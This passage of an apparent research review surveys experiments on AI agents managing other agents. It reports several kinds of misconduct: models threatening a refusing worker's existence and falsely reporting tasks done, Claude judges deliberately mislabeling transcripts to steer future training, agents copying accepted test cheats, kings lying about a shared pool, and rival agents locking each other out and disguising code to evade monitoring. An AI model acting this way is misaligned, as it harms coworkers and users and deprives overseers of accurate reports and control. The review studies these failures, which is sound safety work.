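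Demand effects are a flaw in research on people, because someone who plays a harsh boss to please a psychologist may be a gentle one at work. But a deployed model also reads a prompt that tells it what role to play, so the same effects can shape how it behaves on the job. If it acts as it thinks a manager is supposed to act, real workers and customers suffer the consequences.

Kipnis's chain of effects can occur without feelings, too. Suppose a manager agent threatens to end a worker's run unless its next report is better, and the next report is good. The manager's context now contains the threat followed by the improvement, so the threat looks like the cause. The manager may give the worker too little credit and threaten it again next time. A model could make this mistake about cause and effect even if it had never read anything about bosses.

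Real powers could also change a model's behaviour by giving it more ways to finish its task. A manager that has to deliver by noon and can cut off a slow worker has an option that an ordinary worker lacks, even if the two have identical values.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | What it predicts when a model takes charge |
|---|---|
| Copying | The title changes its conduct even if its powers stay the same, and "prison guard" has a different effect from "mentor" |
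| Opportunity | New powers change its conduct even if nobody calls it a manager, especially when using them helps it finish the task |
| Misplaced credit | It gives identical work a lower rating after it has threatened or rewarded the worker |
| Amplified character | Careful models become more careful and careless models become more careless |
| Weaker checks | Its conduct gets worse when it expects no review, and improves when a reviewer sees its decisions |
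| Responsibility | It asks for more evidence and gives more reasons, especially if its instructions stress that others depend on it |

An average across models can hide amplification. Suppose one model treats another agent unfairly in 4% of cases when the two are peers, and a second model does so in 12%. If power makes every model somewhat worse, the rates might rise to 8% and 16% when the models are in charge. If power amplifies each model's character, they might instead go to 1% and 23%. The average is 12% either way, so a researcher has to look at each model separately to distinguish the two effects.

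The hypotheses would also favour different norms. If power only amplifies character, training a model to behave well everywhere should be mostly enough, as a supporter of the uniform standard would expect. If the title itself makes a model harsher, good conduct as a worker is weak evidence of good conduct as a manager, and developers would have to train and test the model in both positions. If the cause is opportunity, removing unnecessary powers may work better than either kind of training.

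A researcher could use the shared-credential example to test the effect of a title separately from the effect of power. The model would get the same evidence of misuse and the same ability to lock the key in every run, but it would be called a manager in half the runs and a worker in the other half. Any consistent difference in how readily it locks the key would come from the title. A simulation of guards and prisoners usually changes the title and the powers together, so by itself it cannot show whether a model is copying the role or acting on the opportunity its powers give it.

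To isolate the effect of power, the researcher would keep the title the same and vary whether the model can lock the key. She would have to measure something both versions of the model can do, such as rating an identical piece of work or reporting to the firm on what a worker did. Counting lockouts wouldn't work, because only one version can lock the key. Kipnis's figures on persuasion have the same problem.

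## How models use power over others: threats, taking and lockouts

Researchers have put language models in charge of others in several experiments. Some experiments changed only the model's title, some changed only what it could do, and some changed both.

### Threats against a worker that refuses

*Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* uses a test called Manager Coercion Bench. The model works at a fictional analytics company and needs another agent, Atlas, to do a small job, such as tidying a data file or writing up meeting notes. Nobody else can do the job, and Atlas politely refuses every time. The model can write to Atlas again, report that the job is done, or report failure. Each conversation lasts at most 12 turns, and each model has 30 conversations in each version of the test, three for each of ten tasks.

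The researchers score each conversation by the highest step the model reaches on a nine-step ladder of pressure. Step 1 is a plain request. At higher steps, the model reframes the task, then criticises Atlas's competence, and at steps 8 and 9 it threatens Atlas's standing and existence. In the basic version, the model sees the ladder and labels its own messages. In other versions, the researchers hide the ladder and another model does the scoring. The researchers don't instruct the model to apply pressure.

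In the basic version, the model is a "peer coordinator" with no stated authority over Atlas. Even so, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, or 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one of 60. GPT-5.2 jumped from the middle of the escalation ladder to threats within four turns, while Grok and Gemini escalated steadily. DeepSeek threatened a shutdown in nearly every conversation, but in longer ones it later went back to polite requests.

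When Atlas refused because of a real scheduling conflict, Gemini and DeepSeek still threatened its existence every time, though Grok and GPT-5.2 held back somewhat. Grok and Gemini were no gentler when Atlas was a copy of the same model.

The scenario may exaggerate the threats and the gap between developers. In this company, a worker that fails to perform faces decommissioning, so some of the "threats" may have been accurate warnings. Atlas ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 except when it was a copy of Grok or Gemini, so the researchers did not test whether the two Claude models would be as mild with another company's model. Grok and Gemini did not spare their own copies, so sharing a developer with Atlas is probably not the main reason the Claude models were milder, but the test cannot rule it out.

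### What the word "manager" adds

The researchers also told the models that they were Atlas's manager. With the ladder hidden, the four non-Anthropic models made existential threats in 109 of 240 conversations as peers and 166 of 240 as managers. Managers had no more structural power than peers, since both had the same three options and neither could shut Atlas down. The increase therefore came from the role label and the authority it implies.

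The size of the effect is

166/240 − 109/240 = 0.69 − 0.45 = 0.24

or 24 percentage points. If every conversation were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.69 × 0.31/240 + 0.45 × 0.55/240) ≈ 0.044

and the 95% interval would run from about 15 to 32 points.

The conversations are not independent, however, because four models repeated the same ten tasks, and a model that threatens Atlas over a data file once will probably do it again. The effect also varied between models. Gemini already made threats in most conversations as a peer, and the manager label did not raise its rate. If Gemini's rate did not move at all and the other three models each rose by 32 points, the average rise would still be 24 points, but treating the four models as a sample of four would give an interval from about −1 to 49.

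But threats increased in all ten tasks. If the label had no effect and threats were equally likely to rise or fall in each task, they would rise in all ten about once in a thousand tries. The label very probably made these models more threatening, but the experiment is a poor guide to how much it would affect others. The researchers have since added four newer models, Fable 5, Opus 5, Sol and Terra, to the benchmark's public leaderboard.

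Some of the effect may come from the models role-playing. DeepSeek was the only one of the six whose full reasoning the researchers could read. It showed signs of recognising the test in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager but only 4 of 30 as a peer. The conversations with these signs also tended to reach the top of the ladder. But DeepSeek's threats stayed near the maximum both as a manager and as a peer, so recognising the test cannot explain most of them.

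Both sides of the debate can use these figures. A supporter of the uniform standard would say that the models behaved badly as peers too, and that the gap between developers is much larger than the gap between positions. If training removed every threat these models made as peers, and the label still added 24 points, about two-thirds of the managers' threats would disappear. A supporter of the asymmetric standard would worry about the remaining third, because a developer who tested models only as peers would never see it.

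The models that made threats were not always the ones that lied. DeepSeek threatened Atlas constantly but never claimed that the job was done. Grok and Gemini falsely claimed it was done in about two-thirds of the conversations where they had no honest way to report failure and the instructions warned that they would lose the account if the job wasn't finished. Without the warning, Gemini lied in only 5 of 30 conversations, while Grok lied about as often as with it. Gemini's behaviour resembles the conflict of interest that fiduciary law tries to prevent, since it misled its principal more often when its own position was at risk.

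The researchers designed the test to provoke coercion, so its rates do not show how often managers threaten workers in ordinary use. They used one fictional company and one personality for Atlas, and no human checked the scores. They measured threats but did not test whether a model would carry them out. A single instruction not to coerce eliminated the existential threats, so the models could do without them. A manager can also be too lenient, so a low score does not prove good management.

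Atlas never gives in, so the test cannot show how threats affect a worker's output. That effect matters even if AI workers have no interests of their own. Suppose the manager in the shared-credential example tells a worker to explain the suspicious requests or be shut down. The worker may give whatever explanation seems likely to end the pressure, and the manager would then have worse evidence for its decision about the lock than it had before.

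### Guards and prisoners

In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) simulated a prison in which one model played a guard and another played a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. They ran 2,000 conversations on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They dropped Mixtral and Mistral because they kept switching roles or speaking out of turn, and studied the remaining three, Llama 3, Command R and Orca 2. All five are far behind current models.

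The guard was usually the more abusive of the two, and its assigned personality had the largest effect on how toxic the conversation was. Compared with a guard whose personality was left blank, an "abusive" guard raised the share of toxic messages in the conversation by about 25 percentage points, and a "respectful" one lowered it by about 12. A rebellious prisoner added about 10 points. When the prisoner was peaceful, the guard's own share of toxic messages was about 7 points higher than when the prisoner's personality was blank.

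These results fit the evidence that Zimbardo's team coached its guards at Stanford. A model told to be abusive mostly obeys, which shows the effect of instructions rather than rank. The evidence about rank is that abuse also appeared when neither agent had an assigned personality. But Campedelli and colleagues did not run the same conversations between two equals, so they could not measure how much of the abuse came from the role. The guard also had no physical power and could only talk, agree or refuse.

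In some runs the researchers told both agents that the conversation was part of a study inspired by the Stanford experiment. This made little difference to how abusive the agents were. If the models were simply imitating that experiment, a direct reminder should have had a larger effect, although the words "guard" and "prisoner" may already be enough to evoke it.

### Taking from a shared pool

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave some models a real advantage over others in a game called SovSim, whereas a title in a conversation gives a model nothing to take. Four copies of the same model share a pool that starts at $120. In each round they take money in multiples of $3, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. Otherwise it lasts 12 rounds.

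An agent that takes *z* dollars in a round earns

*z*/3 + *R*/4

where *R* is the amount left after everyone has taken. Each $3 therefore gives the taker $1 and costs each of the four agents 75 cents. The taker is 25 cents better off in that round, and the other three lose $2.25 between them.

Borah ran four versions of the game:

- **Equals:** all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each.
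- **Boss:** three workers choose, then the boss sees what they took and chooses last, with the same $30 limit.
- **King:** three peasants choose under the $30 limit, then the king can take anything up to the whole of what is left.
- **King who reports the pool:** the king also tells the peasants how much is in the pool before they choose, and may lie about it.

Take one round with a king. The pool holds $120 and each of the three peasants takes $15, which leaves $75.

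| | King takes $15 | King takes $75 |
|---|---|---|
| Left in the pool | $60 | $0 |
| King earns | 5 + 15 = $20 | 25 + 0 = $25 |
| Each peasant earns | 5 + 15 = $20 | 5 + 0 = $5 |
| Pool in the next round | $120 | none |

The king gains $5 by taking everything, and the peasants lose $45 between them. Unless this is the last round, the king also loses money overall, because emptying the pool ends the game. It would earn $240 from twelve restrained rounds, but only $25 if it emptied the pool in the first. If the peasants kept taking $15 each, a completely selfish king would earn the most, $245, by holding back for eleven rounds and taking everything in the twelfth.

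Most of the models that played king did much worse than that. The table shows how many of each model's five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who reports the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
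| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 55 runs | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

Ten of the 11 models preserved the pool every time as equals, so those runs could not be used to predict which of them would destroy it as kings. GPT-5, Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 also preserved it every time with a boss, but the pool collapsed in all of their runs with a king. This is good evidence that developers should test a model in the position it will hold. It does not show that the model needs a different norm there, because "don't take so much that the pool collapses" would be a good rule for all four agents.

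Gemini 3.1 Flash showed the most restraint as king. It took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in only one of twelve rounds, which kept the pool from running out even though its peasants took more than theirs in every round.

GPT-4o's restraint is harder to interpret. As king, it took modest amounts until the last round, when it took about $75 and wrote that it no longer needed to think about sustainability. A patient, selfish player would do the same. Two human readers judged 90% of the sampled reasoning it wrote as king to be concerned with the group, but the final round suggests that some of this concern was a means to a larger payoff.

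The collapses happened even though the models understood the rules. In a separate quiz, each of the six models Borah tested chose the patient strategy over grabbing immediately at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o mini correctly answered every question about how much an agent could sustainably take, yet as king it ended the game in the first round of every run. Similarly, the models that ignored their own stated confidence when wrong answers were heavily penalized failed to act on what they could work out.

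The five runs per model are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Borah switched off most of the randomness in the models' answers and some models then produced practically identical results each time. Gemini's five successes as king may be little stronger evidence than one. With more randomness, GPT-4o's game with a king still lasted to the end in at least four of five runs, and GPT-4o mini's never did.

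### The leader's limit and the leader's name

The boss and the king both move last and see what the others have taken, but the boss can take no more than $30, so comparing them isolates the effect of that limit fairly well. Borah compared matched pairs of runs for six of the models. The pool lasted longer with a boss in 22 of 30 pairs and with a king in only one. It lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. GPT-5's pool lasted all 12 rounds with a boss and fewer than four with a king.

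The limit removed the most destructive options without improving the models' values, as the opportunity hypothesis would suggest. For a firm, the nearest equivalent would be to let a manager agent redirect at most a quarter of the workers' shared computing budget in an hour. Such a limit protects the workers even if the manager's training has failed, but a manager with a good reason to redirect more would have to ask someone.

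The king's power also changed how its subordinates behaved. GPT-5 took more than an equal share in about 8% of its decisions as a worker under a boss, and in about 64% as a peasant under a king. Its peasants often reasoned that leaving money in the pool was pointless if the king could take everything anyway, so they sometimes contributed to destroying the pool. Borah reports a strong negative correlation between the share that leaders took and how long the pool lasted. Part of that correlation follows from the rules, since a king who takes everything ends the game at once.

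To check whether the models were acting out a story about kings, Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with "Agent D" and "Agent A" and ran the game again on two models. GPT-4o mini still collapsed in all five runs and took 98% of what was left, compared with 96% under the original names. GPT-4o still survived in all five and took 30%, as before. In this game, structural power seems to matter far more than the role label. But these two models were the extremes, since GPT-4o mini destroyed the pool immediately and GPT-4o always preserved it. A model in the middle, such as o3, might react more to a title. The ordinary instructions also give the king a "sovereign right" to take any amount, while the boss's instructions have no similar language, so the boss and king versions differ a little in tone as well as in power.

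In Manager Coercion Bench, by contrast, a label changed behaviour without any change in powers. One likely reason for the difference is that SovSim's instructions state exactly what each agent can do and earn, so a label adds little information. An office conversation doesn't specify how one colleague should speak to another, so the model has to rely on what it has learned about managers. If that is right, titles should matter most for tone and judgement, and powers for what a manager takes or shuts down.

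SovSim's fourth version also gives the king power over information. The king tells the peasants the size of the pool, and they know the figure may be false. Across six models, the king misstated the size in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the six usually gave a figure that was too low, which would encourage the peasants to take less and leave more for the king. Lying did not make the pool collapse measurably sooner, but it shifted money from the peasants to the king, whose average take rose from about 56% to 65% of what was left. Even GPT-4o, which had been very restrained as king, gave a false figure in all 40 rounds it played.

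The game openly allows the king to lie, so a high rate of lying is not surprising. An agent that bluffs in a game may also be honest at work. Still, a manager agent often has the same advantage when it alone sees all the workers' reports and tells each worker how much time or money remains. A firm can easily remove much of this power by letting workers check the true figure themselves.

### How human kings behaved

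SovSim takes its payoffs from an experiment with people. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) divided 280 students into anonymous groups of four to play a single round. A group could earn between $40 and $120 in total. Groups of equals earned well above the minimum. In the common-pool game, adding a boss made no significant difference to group earnings, but adding a king lowered them sharply. Earnings fell because the kings took a lot and because the peasants, who knew what the king could do, left less for him.

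Borah compares the models' first round with these results and concludes that GPT-4o's king was the closest to a human one, because it took $17.40 while the human kings took $18.16. Borah almost certainly misreads the human figure. For the kings, Cox and colleagues plotted $30 minus the amount taken, so $18.16 is what the average king took beyond the first $30, for a total of about $48. Each peasant left an average of $13.41 out of the $30 he could have taken, so the three of them left the king about $70. Borah treats the $13.41 as everything left in the pool, but then the average king could not have taken $18.16.

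On the corrected figures, human kings took about two-thirds of what was available. In their first round, four of the six models compared took fewer dollars than the human kings did, while Llama 3.3 70B ($60) and GPT-4o mini ($72.60) took more. So the models were not generally greedier than people at the start. But the human kings had no later rounds to protect, whereas the models had eleven. The models' last round is therefore a fairer match for the human game, and in that round GPT-4o's king took about $75.

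SovSim leaves out the second half of the human experiment, in which each student began with $10 of their own and could contribute some of it to a group fund, which tripled the money. A king could take from the fund after the others had contributed. Cox and colleagues made the possible final earnings the same as in the common-pool game. The peasants were about as generous in both games, yet the kings took an average of only $0.63 from the contributions, compared with $18.16 beyond their normal limit from the common pool. *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2012) likewise found that unequal power lowered total earnings more when people took from a common pool than when they contributed to one.

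The researchers attribute this to reciprocity. A peasant who contributes his own money has done the king a favour, while one who takes from a common pool has left the king worse off, even if he took very little. The kings had equivalent powers over the same final outcomes but used them differently depending on who seemed to own the money at the start.

This complicates the distinction between a label and a power, because a description of ownership is not exactly either. It also suggests an inexpensive experiment for firms whose agents share a computing budget. The firm could compare giving each worker an allowance that the manager can reclaim with keeping all the money in one pool that the manager controls. The manager would have the same powers in both cases. People would probably take less from the allowances, but nobody has shown that models would.

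### Lockouts between equals

Agents can cut one another off without holding any formal rank. In Anthropic's conflicting-tasks experiment, published in August 2026, three copies of the same Claude model each had a separate computer and access to a fourth machine that ran a Python program. Each copy had instructions to rewrite that program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

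Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped their rivals' programs. Some planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Claude Opus 4.6 planned to have its version of the program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the rival's monitoring script would not stop it.

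Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: one agent won by force, usually by revoking the others' access; all but one agent gave up; all the agents agreed to a truce; or the agents never reached a settlement.

| Model | How its conflicts ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs, sometimes after a lockout that the agents then reversed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes by a lockout first and a truce later |
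| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mostly ended by force or never settled, with dozens of runs unresolved |

The 98% figure for Mythos 5 describes how runs ended, so it does not mean lockouts were rare. A run counts as a truce even if one agent shut out the other two, then apologised and restored their access. A customer who depended on one of the locked-out agents would still have had their service interrupted. Anthropic observes that the Mythos models often managed to lock the others out before reaching a truce, and that greater ability lets a model take forceful action faster.

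Some agents reasoned about a lockout much as the manager with the shared credential would have to. In one run, Mythos Preview considered removing the other two agents' administrator rights. It recognised that this was very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but weighed that against an endless conflict that would leave the system unusable. That comparison was sensible, but the agents generally mistook the cause of the trouble. They overestimated *p* in the earlier formula, because the others were following conflicting instructions and not trying to sabotage anyone. The runs that ended well often did so because an agent realised that its rivals had different orders, wrote to them and asked for a human to step in. Requiring an agent to ask the other for an explanation before cutting it off would have been more useful here than a higher threshold applied to a mistaken belief.

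A peaceful settlement can also fail the people the agents serve. In several runs, Mythos 5's agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language made the program run best. The losers gave up, which meant abandoning their own users' instructions. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral enough for the others to accept. The agents treated one another far better than in the runs that ended by force, but they decided a question that belonged to their principals.

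In another experiment from the same research, Anthropic tested the effect of a title alone. It asked teams of agents to build a game, and told some teams that one agent was the chief executive and that the rest should take assignments from it. The title made little difference, and the games were bad either way. But the researchers measured how well the agents coordinated, not how the chief executive treated the other agents.

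The conflicting-tasks experiment shows that models will use a real power to lock out other agents without being told to, even when they have no authority over those agents. It therefore supports a norm for any agent that can cut off another, whether or not it is a manager. It is weaker evidence about managers, because each agent started with the means to lock out the other two and so had something to gain from a truce. The workers in the shared-credential example cannot lock out their manager, so it could cut them off without risking the same in return.

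## How supervision by models fails: leniency, shared blind spots and ready obedience

A manager can fail without threatening its workers or taking anything from them. It may approve requests it should refuse, miss the same mistakes its workers miss, or make their work worse simply because they do what it asks.

### An indulgent chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices run by an AI agent called Claudius. At first Claudius worked alone, lost money, and gave discounts and free items to staff who pressed for them. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, received Claudius's reports in a chat channel, and announced that every financial decision needed its approval.

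After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Extra refunds can outweigh the savings from fewer discounts, because a refund gives up the whole price. Suppose a shop selling $20 items cuts its 20% discounts from ten a week to two but raises its refunds from two a week to six. It saves $32 on discounts and loses $80 on refunds. Anthropic thinks the real shop may have started making money in spite of Cash.

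Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Neither agent knew that a 1958 US law bans such contracts until another employee told them. The agents also encouraged each other's excesses and sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

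Having a manager may have given Claudius an excuse. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire a staff member as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire, it replied that the decision would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway.

Anthropic judged that a procedure helped the shop more than its manager, Cash, did. Claudius had to check the price and delivery date of a new product with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery times lengthened, but both became realistic. The check worked because it supplied facts the model lacked, such as a supplier's current price, whereas Cash mostly added a second opinion from the same model. An agent that designed and sold merchandise also helped more than Cash, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

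Project Vend was not a controlled experiment. Newer models and better tools arrived during the same period, and the staff grew tired of haggling, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Firmer instructions later corrected some of Cash's faults. Still, Cash did little that a norm against threats and unfair punishment would forbid. It praised Claudius warmly while giving away the firm's money.

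An agent that directs others can also trust the wrong subagent. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) reports that such agents often keep acting on a risky subagent's answer after another subagent has contradicted it. Anthropic tested a related weakness by having Claude models choose routes from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped enough to show which scout was lying. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

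### Judges that protect behaviour they approve of

Some models knowingly give a wrong verdict. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused to help its operator with either an experiment meant to distress AI models or a system for monitoring citizens. The judge only had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant".

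One version of the prompt also said that the developer would use transcripts with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so an honest label would help to train away the refusals. Another version did not mention how the developer would use the labels. Each percentage in the table comes from 90 judgements.

| Judge | Wrong label when an honest one would discourage refusals | Wrong label when the prompt stated no use |
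|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% |

The researchers then reversed the consequence, so that a "compliant" label would discourage obedience. Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 3.3% on the same transcripts. In some cases the judge recognized in its reasoning that the literal answer was "non-compliant", then rejected it because of what future models would learn from it. These judges had understood the transcript and were using the label to influence training.

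The judges could have declined to judge instead. When Lynch and colleagues added a label for declining, the Claude judges mostly used it, but they still gave the wrong verdict in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases. A stricter definition of compliance, under which an ethical refusal could not count as obedience, cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%. The model then gave no valid label in about three-quarters of cases, usually because it refused to. An open refusal is inconvenient, but the firm can respond by finding another judge, which it can't do when a false label goes unnoticed.

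The problem also appeared when the judge had done a long piece of work first. After auditing another model and writing a report, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. In one run, Opus 4.6 accurately described the other model's refusal in its report but still labelled it compliant. A person reading the report could have caught the error, but software that collected only the labels would have missed it.

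Judges from other developers made far fewer errors on the original task, between about 1% and 14% for the four reported. These figures are a poor basis for comparing developers, because the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that matter to Claude models. They were also searching for failures in simulated settings, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Many people would sympathise with a judge that wants future models to refuse to help with mass surveillance. But a strong interest in the outcome is a reason for a judge, human or AI, to step aside, and it does not justify a false finding.

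### One accepted cheat

A mistaken approval can do more harm when other workers see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents worked on programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could honestly fail the test, report it, or cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer it expected.

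When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' earlier programs, where any program that passed the visible tests was automatically labelled "accepted". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The pattern held to varying degrees for every OpenAI model tested. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

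Agents seem to have treated the label "accepted" as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when they also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading only that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A recommendation from the cheating teammate did not increase cheating. When agents could see the cheat without the label, 53 of 84 cheated if the teammate endorsed it in the team chat, and 54 of 84 did if the teammate stayed silent.

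If twenty workers see the record, these rates imply that about 19 will cheat after one accepted cheat, compared with about one otherwise, so a single wrongful approval would lead to about 18 more cheats. The effect in ordinary work is probably much smaller, because few jobs include a test that only a cheat can pass. But the contrast between the label and the teammate's endorsement suggests that whoever decides what counts as accepted should take particular care.

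Rejecting a cheat did not always keep later workers from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where workers could still see a method that worked. Of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record, 59 (34%) cheated themselves. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

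Objections worked best when they came before approval. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted. A manager that asks for objections only after approving the work may therefore be asking too late.

The cheating also carried over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so replacing the agent removed most of the effect. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results show how cheating spreads more clearly than how often it starts.

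### When a manager sends work back

Managers can also harm good work by asking for changes. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five agents write business reports on 43 laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. Two teams, with the same models in the same roles, wrote about each laptop. In one team the manager could order a worker to redo its work, up to twice per report, while in the other the manager could only comment.

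A panel of five models gave higher scores to teams whose manager could only comment than to teams whose manager could send work back. The difference was small, with average usefulness scores of 4.72 and 4.62 out of 5. The effect size was 0.42 for usefulness and 0.34 for clarity, measured in standard deviations of the difference between paired reports. Two people also compared pairs of reports, and one preferred the comment-only team's report in 14 of 20 pairs while the other preferred it in 7 of 19. Teams whose manager could send work back used 51.5% more tokens.

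The problem arose during revision, since the first drafts were indistinguishable from the other team's reports. When the manager sent a draft back, the writer typically kept about 88% of the text and added qualifications. The finished reports from these teams contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". The writers softened their claims even though they faced no penalty for ignoring the manager. They also had little to correct, since 85 of the 86 reports gave every product specification correctly.

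Some of the added hedges may have been justified, since a word count does not show whether a hedge is sensible caution or evasion. The comment-only teams never revised their reports, so the experiment does not show whether a request from a colleague would have had the same effect. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should send work back only for a problem it can verify, such as a failed factual check or a missing section. They did not test this rule directly, but it fits Project Vend, where checking facts helped more than getting another opinion.

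### Managers that workers cannot see

Some systems hide the manager from the agents it directs. Fukui (2026) studied this in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, using 365 runs with groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some groups had a visible leader, some had none, and in the rest a hidden coordinator's summaries reached the workers as updates to "team policy".

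In about half the runs, an automated building manager made increasingly abusive demands, and finally ordered the group to choose someone to send out into the freezing cold. The agents could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write private monologues. Fukui combined three measures into a "dissociation" score:

*D* = *z*(private monologue) + *z*(protective words) − *z*(sexual words)

When all the agents also had a long list of ethical instructions, groups with a hidden coordinator scored 0.975 standard deviations higher than groups with a visible leader (95% interval 0.48 to 1.55). Hidden coordinators kept 44% of their actions private, compared with 22% for visible leaders.

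That difference has a simpler explanation than dissociation. The hidden coordinator's prompt said that the other members could not directly see its statements, so it had little reason to speak publicly. The workers' prompt did not say this, so it is harder to explain in the same way why they kept 11% of their actions private under a hidden coordinator and 5% under a visible leader. But Fukui had not planned the comparisons between roles in advance, and they come from a single model.

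In the other runs, the groups reviewed a software specification with three planted faults. Every group found at least one, whatever its structure. Fukui concludes that checking a team's output would miss the harm done by a hidden manager. But the keyword scoring also registered hits in all 60 reviews of specifications without planted faults, so it was too crude to show that work quality stayed the same. A better reason to tell workers who directs them is that they can then question a decision, which is hard to do when it arrives as an anonymous policy update.

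### Obedience from below

Workers could catch some of a manager's mistakes if they were willing to refuse. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models play 14 pairs of unequal roles, such as school principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef. In one test, one agent made a request that the other should refuse, and in another, one agent tried to change the other's mind.

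| Model | Unsafe request succeeds: from below | From above | Persuasion succeeds: from below | From above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% | 20.5% | 26.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4% | 8.7% | 18.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 18.2% |

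Every model was more likely to comply with an unsafe request when it came from a superior. For GPT-5, the success rate of these requests rose by 2.2 percentage points, a relative increase of about two-fifths. But every model still refused at least 88% of unsafe requests from superiors. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini said the models were copying the dynamics of real conversations.

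The exact figures should be read with caution because GPT-5 judged whether each request had succeeded, and its verdicts on unsafe requests were right only about 80% of the time when checked against human readers. The researchers also report a second, lower pair of rates for Qwen 2.5 7B, with the gap in the same direction. Larger models tended to have smaller gaps, and one version of Mistral had essentially none. When the researchers described the effect to GPT-5 and told the model not to show it, unsafe requests succeeded only 0.3% of the time when they came from above and 0.2% when they came from below.

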